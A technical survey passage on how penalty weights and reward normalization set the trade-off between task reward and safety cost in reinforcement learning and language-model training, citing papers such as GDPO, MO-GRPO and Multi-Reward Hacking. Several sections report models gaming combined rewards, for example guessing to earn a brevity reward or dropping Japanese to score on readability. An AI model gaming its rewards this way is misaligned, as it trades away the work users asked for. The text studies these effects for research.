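They also tried setting the weights by hand in a medium-sized model. They gave ideal answers 1 point, disallowed answers −1 and the other classes values in between, then repeated the run with all values multiplied by ten. Judging by the paper's text, two column headings in the results table appear to be swapped. With the headings corrected, the larger weights reduced unsafe answers from 3.8 to 1.4 percent and raised needless refusals from 9.7 to 12.3 percent. The fitted weights gave 5.5 percent unsafe answers and 6.3 percent needless refusals,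 so fitting mainly reduced refusals while increasing unsafe answers.

Adding the fitted rules to a reward model that already included human safety data had a similar effect. In medium-sized models, needless refusals fell from 24.7 to 8.3 percent, while unsafe answers rose from 0.7 to 3.8 percent.

### A fixed penalty above a limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed weight that applies only when the average safety cost exceeds a limit d. Their objective is

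average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

Below the limit, the exchange rate is zero, and a further reduction in harm earns nothing. Above it, each unit of cost must be worth λ units of reward. Pandit and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. They also state that its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if

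λ ≥ R_max / ε

where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. For rewards from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the weight must be at least 1,000.

A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can score higher only if its extra reward offsets the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, the extra reward is at most R_max, so the excess cost is at most R_max / λ. But the theorem also allows rewards as low as −R_max. The extra reward could then be twice as large, so the weight would have to double to give the same bound.

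*CSPO* explains why the shape of the penalty matters. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess cost, is almost flat just above the limit, so it barely penalizes small violations. Matching the constrained problem exactly then typically requires an infinite weight. The penalty that Pandit and colleagues use has a sharp corner at the limit, which allows a finite weight to work. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a penalty of this shape gives exactly the constrained solution once its weight reaches the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight the constrained problem itself puts on a unit of cost. Designers usually don't know this multiplier in advance. The bound of Pandit and colleagues doesn't require it, but accepts a small violation.

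The guarantee covers the average cost, as scored by a cost model, at the exact maximum of the objective. It assumes that some policy can meet the limit and that training finds the maximum, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary neural networks. The actual training also included a term that kept the model close to its starting point, which the theorem leaves out. A limit on the average still permits individual harmful answers. If the cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, a limit of 0.05 allows 5 percent of answers to be harmful. The average also applies to a particular mix of prompts, which users can change by writing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

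Pandit and colleagues prove a stronger result for choosing among finished answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus penalty. If the penalty weight is large enough and at least one answer is within the cost limit, the chosen answer's cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This holds for each prompt separately and doesn't depend on successful training, but it still relies on the cost model's scores.

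Human reviewers checked the answers that the new cost model had marked safe on a set of 100 prompts. They confirmed 90 of 92 from the new system and 73 of 76 from Safe RLHF, which adjusts its penalty weight during training. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the cost model rated 106 of the new system's answers safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's. This comparison favors the new system because the same cost model supplied its training signal. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed weight.

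## Normalizing rewards and costs to a common scale

A fixed penalty weight works only for the units it was tuned in, as the delivery robot showed when a colleague changed the points per parcel. Normalization removes this dependence by dividing each score by a measure of its own spread. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If σ_R is the standard deviation of the task reward and σ_C that of the safety cost, the objective becomes

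R / σ_R − λ · C / σ_C

The exchange rate is now λ · σ_R / σ_C units of task reward per unit of cost.

Suppose the robot's daily deliveries have a standard deviation of 5 parcels, its daily collisions have a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 1. One collision then offsets five parcels. If each parcel is rescored as 10 points, σ_R rises to 50 points and a collision offsets 50 points, which is still five parcels. But if the robot improves until its collisions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a collision offsets 50 parcels, even though nobody has decided that collisions are worse.

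### Running averages in Atari games

An early version of the method came from work on Atari games, whose scores are on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. DQN, a 2015 program that learned many of these games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, object that clipping changes the objective, because the program learns to collect frequent rewards rather than large ones. Clipping a safety cost in the same way would count all harms with a cost above 1 equally.

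Their replacement, PopArt, keeps a running average μ of the returns that the network is learning to predict, and a running average ν of their squares. Each new return Y updates both:

μ ← (1 − β) · μ + β · Y

ν ← (1 − β) · ν + β · Y²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The small number β sets how quickly old returns lose influence. The network learns to predict (Y − μ) / σ, and whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in the original units stay the same.

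Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one network on 57 Atari games, with a separate μ and σ for each game. Without normalization, games with large or frequent rewards and games the network already plays well produce the largest updates and crowd out learning on the rest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, PopArt raised the median score on unclipped rewards from 0.3 to 107. Atari researchers later switched to a function that compresses large values, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as the dominant method by then.

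PopArt does not change the exchange rate if a program has one combined reward, because it divides the parcel reward and the collision cost by the same σ. Hessel and colleagues used it to set how much each game counts in training a shared network. Treating the games equally is reasonable because the benchmark counts them equally. A designer who normalizes task reward and safety cost separately assumes that deliveries and collisions should also count equally, which is a much bigger assumption.

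PopArt also limits how large a rare disaster can be after normalization. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalized return can't exceed √((1 − β) / β) in size, or about 100 when β is 0.0001. If past returns had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a disaster worth −100 becomes about −71, one worth −1,000 becomes −99.5, and one worth −1,000,000 becomes −100. This protects the network from a single huge update. The network can still learn from repeated experience how bad each disaster is, because PopArt converts predictions back to the original units. Schemes without that conversion lose the difference in severity between disasters.

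### Balancing the size of the gradients

The gradient of a score is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that score fastest, and its length shows how fast. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, normalize the gradients instead of the scores. Their update is

(1 − u) · ∇R − u · b · ∇C

where ∇R and ∇C are the gradients of expected task reward and expected cost, u is λ / (1 + λ), and b is the length of ∇R divided by the length of ∇C. At λ = 1 the two terms pull equally hard. If someone multiplies the task reward by ten, ∇R becomes ten times as long, b grows by the same factor, and the balance holds.

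The team tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, after multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The three versions learned very differently without balancing, but their learning curves were nearly identical with it.

In this system an algorithm keeps adjusting λ to meet a cost limit, and the limit determines how much harm remains. Balancing the gradients with a fixed λ couldn't control the amount of harm in this way. At a point in the middle of the Pareto front, no small change improves both scores, so ∇R and ∇C point the same way. Balancing gives them the same length, so they cancel at λ = 1. That happens at every such point, so training could stop at a fast policy or a careful one, depending on where it first reached the front. At all of these points, a λ above 1 would push training toward lower cost, and a λ below 1 would push it toward higher reward. A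 fixed weight on balanced gradients therefore doesn't correspond to any particular number of parcels per collision.

*CSPO* divides the correction for exceeding a cost limit by the squared length of the cost gradient, which prevents overshooting where cost changes steeply. Apart from the effect of a small constant in the formula, changing the units of the cost and its limit does not change the correction. The correction becomes zero once the policy meets the limit, so it changes the path of training but not the solutions.

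### Limiting how far each objective can move the policy

Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran their rescaling experiments, in which the weighted sum did badly, to test their own method, MO-MPO. With this method, the designer sets a limit ε_k on how far each objective k may move the policy in one update, instead of setting weights.

The program first learns Q_k, the return that each action can be expected to bring on objective k. It then finds the action probabilities q_k that raise this return the most while staying within the limit. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution has the form

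q_k(action) ∝ π(action) · exp(Q_k(action) / η_k)

where π is the current policy and η_k is a number calculated so that the distance comes to ε_k. Finally, the program trains a single policy to match the q_k of all the objectives as closely as it can.

Multiplying an objective's rewards by 20 multiplies both Q_k and η_k by 20, so q_k doesn't change. In the three-action test, MO-MPO ended with the same policies before and after the rescaling under all three preferences. With MO-MPO, the simulated humanoid still reached high task reward when its energy penalty was ten times larger. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of trade-offs a set of policies covers. MO-MPO's hypervolume was 18 percent higher than the weighted sum's with the original penalty and about 2.7 times as high with the larger one. The gains were small in the two tasks closest to safety, where a robot hand had to press a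 block or turn a dial while avoiding high-speed collisions. MO-MPO's hypervolume was 16.4 for pressing and 15.4 for turning, compared with 16.2 and 14.4 for the weighted sum.

For small limits, η_k is approximately σ_k / √(2ε_k), where σ_k is the standard deviation of Q_k over the actions the current policy might take. MO-MPO thus roughly divides each objective by its standard deviation and weights it by √ε_k. The researchers favored one objective by using limits of 0.01 and 0.002, which gave it about 2.2 times the weight of the other. These limits are easier to set than raw weights because setting them doesn't require knowing the units. But a limit on how far collisions can move the policy doesn't determine how many parcels a collision is worth.

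### Normalizing within a group of answers

Many language-model developers use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and each answer j receives a score r_j. Its advantage is

A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Comparing answers with each other saves the developer from training a second network to predict scores. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and normalize the total.

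*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) shows how normalizing the total reward can lose information, using an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same, and an answer that passes both tests gets no more credit than one that passes a single test.

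GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

A_j = w₁ · (r₁ⱼ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + w₂ · (r₂ⱼ − mean(r₂)) / std(r₂) + …

With equal weights of 1, two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 still get −0.71 and 0.71, because the reward that both answers fail contributes nothing. Answers with totals of 0 and 2 now get −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

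In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately, without the final step. They prove that when developers sum uncorrelated rewards before normalizing, each reward's correlation with the advantage is proportional to its standard deviation. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71, or 1/√K for K rewards. It also keeps the ranking of answers the same when a reward's units change.

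The MO-GRPO translation experiment shows why normalizing rewards can matter. Models were trained to translate English into readable Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all, since plain English got a readability score of 0.99 in one example. On the test set, its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A language-model judge preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the original model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for GRPO.

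Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on calling external tools. Correct formatting earned 0 or 1, and the correctness of the call earned between −3 and 3. The results are averages over five runs:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
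| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains are consistent but modest. The second row shows that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation failed badly on format. A plausible reason is that when all the answers in a group are equally correct, they differ only in format. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference, while subtraction alone leaves it at 1 point in a task where correctness can vary by 6.

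Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, which compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO on science questions, again rewarding format and accuracy. GDPO's overall score was higher on one model (45.0 against 41.4), about the same on a second (63.3 against 63.2) and slightly lower on a third (68.0 against 68.7). They were promoting a rival method, but their description of GDPO as implicit reward weighting is fair, because GDPO still weights the rewards and the spread of scores in each group helps set those weights.

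### One violation among sixteen answers

Suppose a violation has a harm score of h, a harmless answer has a cost of 0, and a fraction p of the group's answers violate. The standard deviation of the cost is h · √(p(1 − p)). After normalization, the gap between violating and complying is

h / (h · √(p(1 − p))) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

The harm score cancels. Multiplying the gap by σ_R, the standard deviation of task reward in the group, gives the task reward that makes up for one violation when both weights are 1. For a group of 16:

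| Violations | Normalized gap | Offsetting task reward if σ_R = 0.5 | Offsetting task reward if σ_R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 4.13 | 2.07 | 8.26 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 1.51 | 6.05 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 4.62 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 4.13 | 2.07 | 8.26 |

These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *C-MORAL* (2026) does when it applies GDPO to molecule design. In their example, Liu and colleagues divide by the group size minus one, which gives 4.00 for one violation and 1.94 for eight.

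The penalty for a violation is lowest when half the answers violate, and it roughly doubles as violations become rare. It also depends on how much the answers differ in helpfulness. Its maximum is G / √(G − 1), where G is the number of answers sampled per prompt, which gives 2.31 for groups of 4, 4.13 for groups of 16 and 8.06 for groups of 64. This limit is another form of the PopArt bound by van Hasselt and colleagues. The advantage of a lone violator is −√(G − 1), or −3.87 in a group of 16, and the PopArt bound has the same magnitude when β is 1/G.

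If no answer in a group contains a violation, the cost has no spread and contributes nothing to the update. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, a safeguard that *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes for rewards that barely vary within a group. For a model that violates once in 1,000 answers, about 98 percent of groups of 16 contain no violation, so those updates depend on task reward alone. Any method that learns from sampled answers has trouble with rare harms. The usual remedy is a penalty large enough to make up for the rarity, but under normalization, raising the harm score from 1 to 100 has no effect. The designer can still raise the weight on the normalized cost, which raises the penalty for minor and catastrophic violations by the same factor.

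Suppose an insult has a harm score of 1, bomb-making instructions have a score of 100, and harmless answers have a score of 0. If the insult and the instructions appear in separate groups, each with 15 harmless answers, both have a normalized gap of 4.13 from the harmless answers. If they appear in the same group with 14 harmless answers, the gap is still 4.13 for the instructions but only 0.04 for the insult, so the insult's penalty is about a hundred times smaller because the group contains a worse answer.

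In a group of two where one answer is more helpful and the other is less harmful, the normalized gaps in helpfulness and harm are always the same size. With equal weights they cancel, even if the difference in harm is large and the gain in helpfulness is slight. If the weights differ, the answer that does better on the more heavily weighted objective always scores higher.

### What summing first preserves

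Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues at the Mila institute argue in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that adding rewards and costs before normalizing them distorts the designer's weights. The normalized cost then gets a weight of λ · σ_C / σ_S, where λ is the weight the designer chose for the cost, and σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of the cost and the total. This weight changes from group to group. Normalizing rewards and costs separately keeps it at λ.

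Their argument measures weights in standard deviations. In the original units, summing first preserves the exchange rate within a group exactly, because it divides everything by the same number. Separate normalization is what changes the rate, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. The table assumes 16 answers with one violation, a penalty weight of 1, and task rewards that have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with the violation:

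| Method | Harm score | Advantage lost by violating | Advantage gained per point of task reward | Points per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum first | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Sum first | 100 | 4.13 | 0.04 | 100 |
| Normalize separately | 1 | 4.13 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Normalize separately | 100 | 4.13 | 1 | 4.13 |

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the original reward scales were chosen. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained models to caption images and adopted GDPO partly because summing the rewards first can't distinguish two answers with the same total. That is a defect if the scales are accidental. But if someone has deliberately set the penalty for a collision equal to the reward for five parcels, two outcomes with the same total are equally good by that standard, and training should treat them alike.

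Summing first has a serious flaw when groups differ. If every answer in a group earns the same task reward, only the cost varies, and dividing by σ_S rescales it to unit standard deviation however small the penalty weight. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid where 20 percent of the tiles were lava. With summing first, a lava weight of 0.01 already cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. With separate normalization, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. The goal reward was all or nothing, so groups with identical task rewards were probably common. Someone who wanted the agent to avoid lava might prefer the first result, but a weight of 0.01 expresses only a weak preference for avoiding it.

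Another problem, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* points out, is that dividing by the total's standard deviation magnifies noise when two components offset each other, because the total then barely varies. With a safety penalty, this happens when the more helpful answers are also more harmful and the penalty roughly cancels their extra helpfulness. If unsafe answers score 5 for helpfulness and lose 3 to the penalty, while safe ones score 2, every total is about 2 and small scoring errors determine which answers training favors.

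Girgis and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a driving benchmark, starting from a model that had learned by imitation. The equal weights were 0.25 for each of four objectives. The tuned weights put 0.8 on staying within the drivable area, 0.1 on avoiding collisions and 0.05 on each of the others. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Progress | Overall |
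|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Sum first, equal weights | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Normalize separately, equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Sum first, tuned weights | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Normalize separately, tuned weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |

Separate normalization did better with both sets of weights, but it didn't produce an acceptable trade-off. In all four runs, the car made more progress but collided more often than before reinforcement learning. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow spoken or written instructions, also normalizes task reward and safety cost separately, but combines them with a multiplier that responds to a cost limit.

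### Equal spread and equal importance

Normalization lets a designer combine scores without knowing their units. It also makes a setting that works on one task more likely to work on another, and a single extreme score less likely to derail training. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that normalizing can separate a component's natural magnitude from its relative importance. Someone still has to choose that importance after the magnitude is removed, and a designer who gives every normalized score a weight of 1 is treating the components as equally important by default.

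Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its spread, on a program that chose among 50 actions. Each action had three rewards built from the same underlying value, plus random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second. GRPO mostly optimized the noisiest reward, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Dividing by the spread made sense here because a large spread meant a lot of noise. The spread of a safety cost also depends on how often the model currently does harm, so dividing by it can reduce the weight on a harm just because it is more common.

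Rewards and costs can also be scaled by measures other than the standard deviation, and van Hasselt and colleagues leave open whether the mean and variance are always the best choice. For one violation among 16 answers, the gap between the violating answer and the others is 4.13 when divided by the standard deviation, 1 when divided by the range (the difference between the highest and lowest cost), and 8.5 when divided by the average distance from the mean. All three methods remove the units, but the resulting gaps differ more than eightfold for the same violation. Some philosophers defend equal variance as a fair way to weigh rival moral theories, but GDPO and MO-GRPO use it to keep one reward from dominating another. Changing the weights afterward may not correct for the choice of scale, since Liu and colleagues found that moderate changes often had little effect on what the model learned.

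## Why the assigned weights do not determine the learned priorities

When a developer halves the weight on a rule, the model sometimes breaks it barely more often than before. One possible reason is that the new weight still favors the same behavior. Another is that training stops before the model learns the behavior that the new weight favors.

### Lowering the weight on a length limit

Liu and colleagues varied a weight in this way on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. During training on math problems, a correct answer earned 1 point. An answer of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) earned a further w points. The length limit stands in for a safety rule because it is a yes-or-no requirement that competes with the task. Before training, 85.6 percent of the model's answers on the AIME, a hard math competition, exceeded the limit, and 55.4 percent were correct.

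The experiments tested four values of w with GRPO and with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. A second set repeated these runs but gave the length reward only to correct answers. Each cell shows the share of AIME answers over the length limit, then the accuracy.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length reward only if correct | GDPO, length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
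| 1 | 2.1% / 50.2% | 0.2% / 53.1% | 29.2% / 53.3% | 12.3% / 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% / 51.2% | 1.5% / 54.4% | 38.3% / 55.5% | 31.9% / 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% / 52.1% | 0.8% / 53.8% | 43.8% / 56.5% | 32.1% / 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% / 53.3% | 3.9% / 54.7% | 51.2% / 56.8% | 32.8% / 57.7% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight barely changed the number of violations, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. The smallest differences mean little because the test had only 30 problems with 16 answers each, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points corresponds to a single answer.

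Liu and colleagues' explanation is that writing less is easier to learn than solving harder problems. When they trained a smaller model with equal weights, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, short wrong answers no longer earned it, and length violations rose each time they lowered its weight. Under GDPO, though, nearly all of the rise came with the first cut.

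The same restriction would be risky for a real safety rule, because a safe but unhelpful answer would get no reward for being safe. A designer who puts safety first would instead reward helpfulness only in safe answers.

Raising the weight on an objective can also fail to improve performance on it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) trained two language models to draw business process diagrams, testing 48 configurations. Putting extra weight on one kind of quality didn't improve it, and sometimes the model collapsed into producing poor diagrams. A penalty for invalid diagrams was essential for one model and made no difference to the other.

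### What the weights favor

The best possible policy does respond to the weights in a predictable direction. Suppose policy 1 is best at penalty weight λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher weight λ₂. Each scores at least as well as the other under its own weight:

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ can't exceed C₁. A higher penalty weight never raises the cost of the best policy, but it may leave the cost unchanged. The delivery robot's careful policy scores higher than its fast one at every weight above 5, so raising the weight from 6 to 60 doesn't change which policy is better.

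The length experiment may be partly an example of this. When the two rewards are added, a long answer scores higher on average only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than the weight w. At a weight of 0.5, it must add more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25, more than 25. Long answers probably help that much on only a few problems, so a model that maximized the combined reward might also keep nearly all its answers short.

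Restricting the length reward to correct answers changes this calculation. If a short answer is correct with probability q, it now earns q(1 + w) on average, and a long answer must be correct more often than that. Take a problem that the model solves 20 percent of the time with a short answer:

| Length weight | Accuracy a long answer needs, rewards added | Accuracy a long answer needs, length reward only if correct |
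|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 120%, which is impossible | over 40% |
| 0.25 | over 45% | over 25% |

The restriction therefore changed the exchange rate itself, as well as making the weights easier to use. GDPO's normalization changes these thresholds again.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that equal weights can favor the easier reward. In one example, a model can make either a quick guess or a careful attempt. Each has a 10 percent chance of earning both the correctness and the brevity reward. Otherwise, the guess always earns the brevity reward, and the careful attempt earns the correctness reward 90 percent of the time. With each reward worth one point, the guess averages 1.1 points and the careful attempt 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized form of GRPO ends up guessing every time, even if the model starts with nine careful attempts for every guess.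 Training does reach the optimum in this case, so the problem is the choice of weights.

If the brevity reward has weight w, the careful attempt, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, scores higher whenever w is below 0.9. A model that succeeded only 30 percent of the time would need a weight below 0.3. This may help explain why, in experiments by Li and colleagues, a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. Lowering the weight delayed the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it. Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers worked much better. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of four answers was correct was 58.1 percent with this rule and 22.0 percent when they added the two rewards together.

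### One small update

To see how training can miss the optimum, it helps to look at a single update. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for how each objective changes:

change in objective m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

Here r_m is an answer's score on objective m, s is its combined score, and η is a small step size. The covariance is computed over the model's current answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive when answers that score well on the objective also tend to have high combined scores. The objective improves if the covariance is positive and gets worse if it is negative. The rule describes an idealized update that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηs) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

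Lu and Jiang illustrate the rule with two possible answers. Suppose the safe one has a safety score of 1 and a combined score of 2, while the unsafe one has a safety score of 0 and a combined score of 3. If the model gives the unsafe answer 20 percent of the time, the covariance is

0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0) × (2 − 3) = −0.16

With a step size of 0.1, the rule predicts that average safety falls by 0.016, and the exact fall is 0.0165. The model gives the unsafe answer 40 percent of the time after 10 updates and 97 percent after 50, while the average combined score rises from 2.2 to 2.97.

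Safety falls here because the weights give the unsafe answer a higher score. Adding a third answer shows how safety can fall even when a safe answer scores highest. In the table below, the combined score is helpfulness (0, 2 or 3) plus 1 point if the answer is safe, and the step size is again 0.1.

| Answer | Combined score | Share at start | After 10 updates | After 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
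| Refusal | 1 | 50% | 24.6% | 0.5% |
| Helpful but unsafe | 2 | 49% | 65.5% | 10.8% |
| Helpful and safe | 4 | 1% | 9.9% | 88.7% |
| All safe answers | | 51% | 34.5% | 89.2% |

The best answer under these weights is safe, but a developer who stopped after 10 updates would have a less safe model than at the start. If the model initially gave the best answer once in a million times, that answer would take about 66 updates to overtake the unsafe one. Real training uses sampled answers, so the best answer might never appear.

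For a weighted sum of task reward and λ times a safety score, the covariance that determines the change in safety is

Cov(safety, task reward) + λ · Var(safety)

Both terms depend on the model's current answers, so the same λ can lower safety early in training and raise it later, as in the table.

### Nine ways to combine the scores

Lu and Jiang also compared nine established ways of combining scores, including a plain weighted sum, methods that adjust the weights during training, and methods that combine gradients. They trained three small language models on math problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted a run as interference if one objective improved while another fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15 percent of its range.

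With Lu and Jiang's own method included as a tenth, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective harmed. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, only the plain weighted sum showed interference. Lu and Jiang's theoretical analysis links this difference partly to how likely a model already is to give the best answer, which also mattered in the three-answer example. They treat the analysis mainly as an explanation, because some of its quantities require too much computation for modern language models.

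To check whether training was simply unstable, they trained one Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5 percent, compared with 35.9 percent when they added all three rewards with equal weights. Combining the objectives clearly reduced accuracy, but it may also have produced what the weights favored:

| Training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 2.03 |
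| All three rewards | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 2.32 |

The second model is better by the equal-weight sum. The comparison is rough because the two runs had different standards for conciseness. An answer counted as concise if it was shorter than the average answer so far in the same run.

The covariance rule matched only some of the results in these experiments. On a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance for about 42 percent of prompts, and helpfulness declined, as the rule would suggest. But on a programming test, the pass rate fell from 56.5 to 42.4 percent even though its covariance was positive on nearly every prompt. Lu and Jiang respond that the rule covers only one update. That explanation seems incomplete, since a series of updates with positive covariance should add up to an improvement. Another likely reason is that real training changes a shared network,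 so learning from one prompt also alters the answers to others.

These results provide little evidence about actual safety scores. Lu and Jiang included a safety dataset, but their toxicity classifier rated the model 0.999 out of 1 before training, which left almost no room for improvement. *GD²PO* (2026) reports that helpfulness and harmlessness rewards tended to improve together when a model was trained on both. Safety may therefore conflict with helpfulness less than brevity conflicts with accuracy, at least on that dataset.

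### Weights that change during training

If a fixed weight has different effects at different stages, a program could adjust it during training. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever a running average of its covariance is below a target, and never lowers a weight. With the highest target they tried, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, from a third of the total to 74 percent. Final accuracy on the math problems rose from 35.8 to 43.5 percent, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

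COVER was less reliable in other settings. On a larger model, only the lowest target consistently reduced the loss of accuracy. In a summarization task, COVER did not stop summaries from shrinking to about 4 tokens and losing most of their content.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two other methods. One multiplies the whole reward by up to 2 when the model extends the Pareto front and by 0.5 when it doesn't. This leaves the exchange rate unchanged, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it entirely. The other does change the rate. It updates each weight by

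w_i ← w_i · exp(η · I_i / μ)

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. I_i is the inner product of objective i's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and μ controls how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and agrees with the others.

On math problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and GRPO, this method reached 83.6 percent accuracy with answers averaging 650 tokens. Three sets of fixed weights reached 83.0 to 83.6 percent accuracy with answers averaging 831 to 861 tokens. The method's answers were shorter even though the weight on conciseness dropped from a third to about a fifth. Lu and colleagues also report better trade-offs between accuracy and resistance to attacks in database code. But the benefit depends on the model. When Lu and Jiang tried the method on a small Qwen2.5 model, its final accuracy was 36.1 percent, about the same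 as with equal fixed weights.

The rule could work badly for safety. Suppose the task gradient has length 3, the safety gradient has length 1, and they point in opposite directions. Then I is 6 for the task and −2 for safety. If both weights start at 0.5 and η/μ is 0.1, one update raises the task weight to 0.69 and lowers the safety weight to 0.31. The task reward needed to offset the loss of one unit of safety falls from 1 to 0.45. Lu and colleagues designed this method for cases where nobody has specified preferences, which doesn't describe most safety rules well.

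Computing a separate gradient for each objective is also slow. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that it made each training step 159 to 189 percent longer. Their method, SAW, adds less than 3 percent. It sets each weight in proportion to the score's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), on the reasoning that a model has little more to learn from a score that barely varies. Adding SAW to GRPO raised accuracy on a tool-use test from 32.6 to 33.5 percent for a smaller model and from 36.3 to 36.4 percent for a larger one. Summaries improved from 18.2 to 18.8 points out of 20. These gains are small, and He and colleagues averaged over four test runs, which doesn't remove chance differences between training runs.

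If safe answers score 1 and violations score 0, the safety coefficient is 1 when half the answers are safe and about 0.1 when 99 percent are. If helpfulness keeps a coefficient of 0.5, a violation offsets 2 points of helpfulness at the first stage and only 0.2 at the second. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also shifts weight away from nearly satisfied objectives, and it acknowledges that its method does not require the model to preserve earlier gains.

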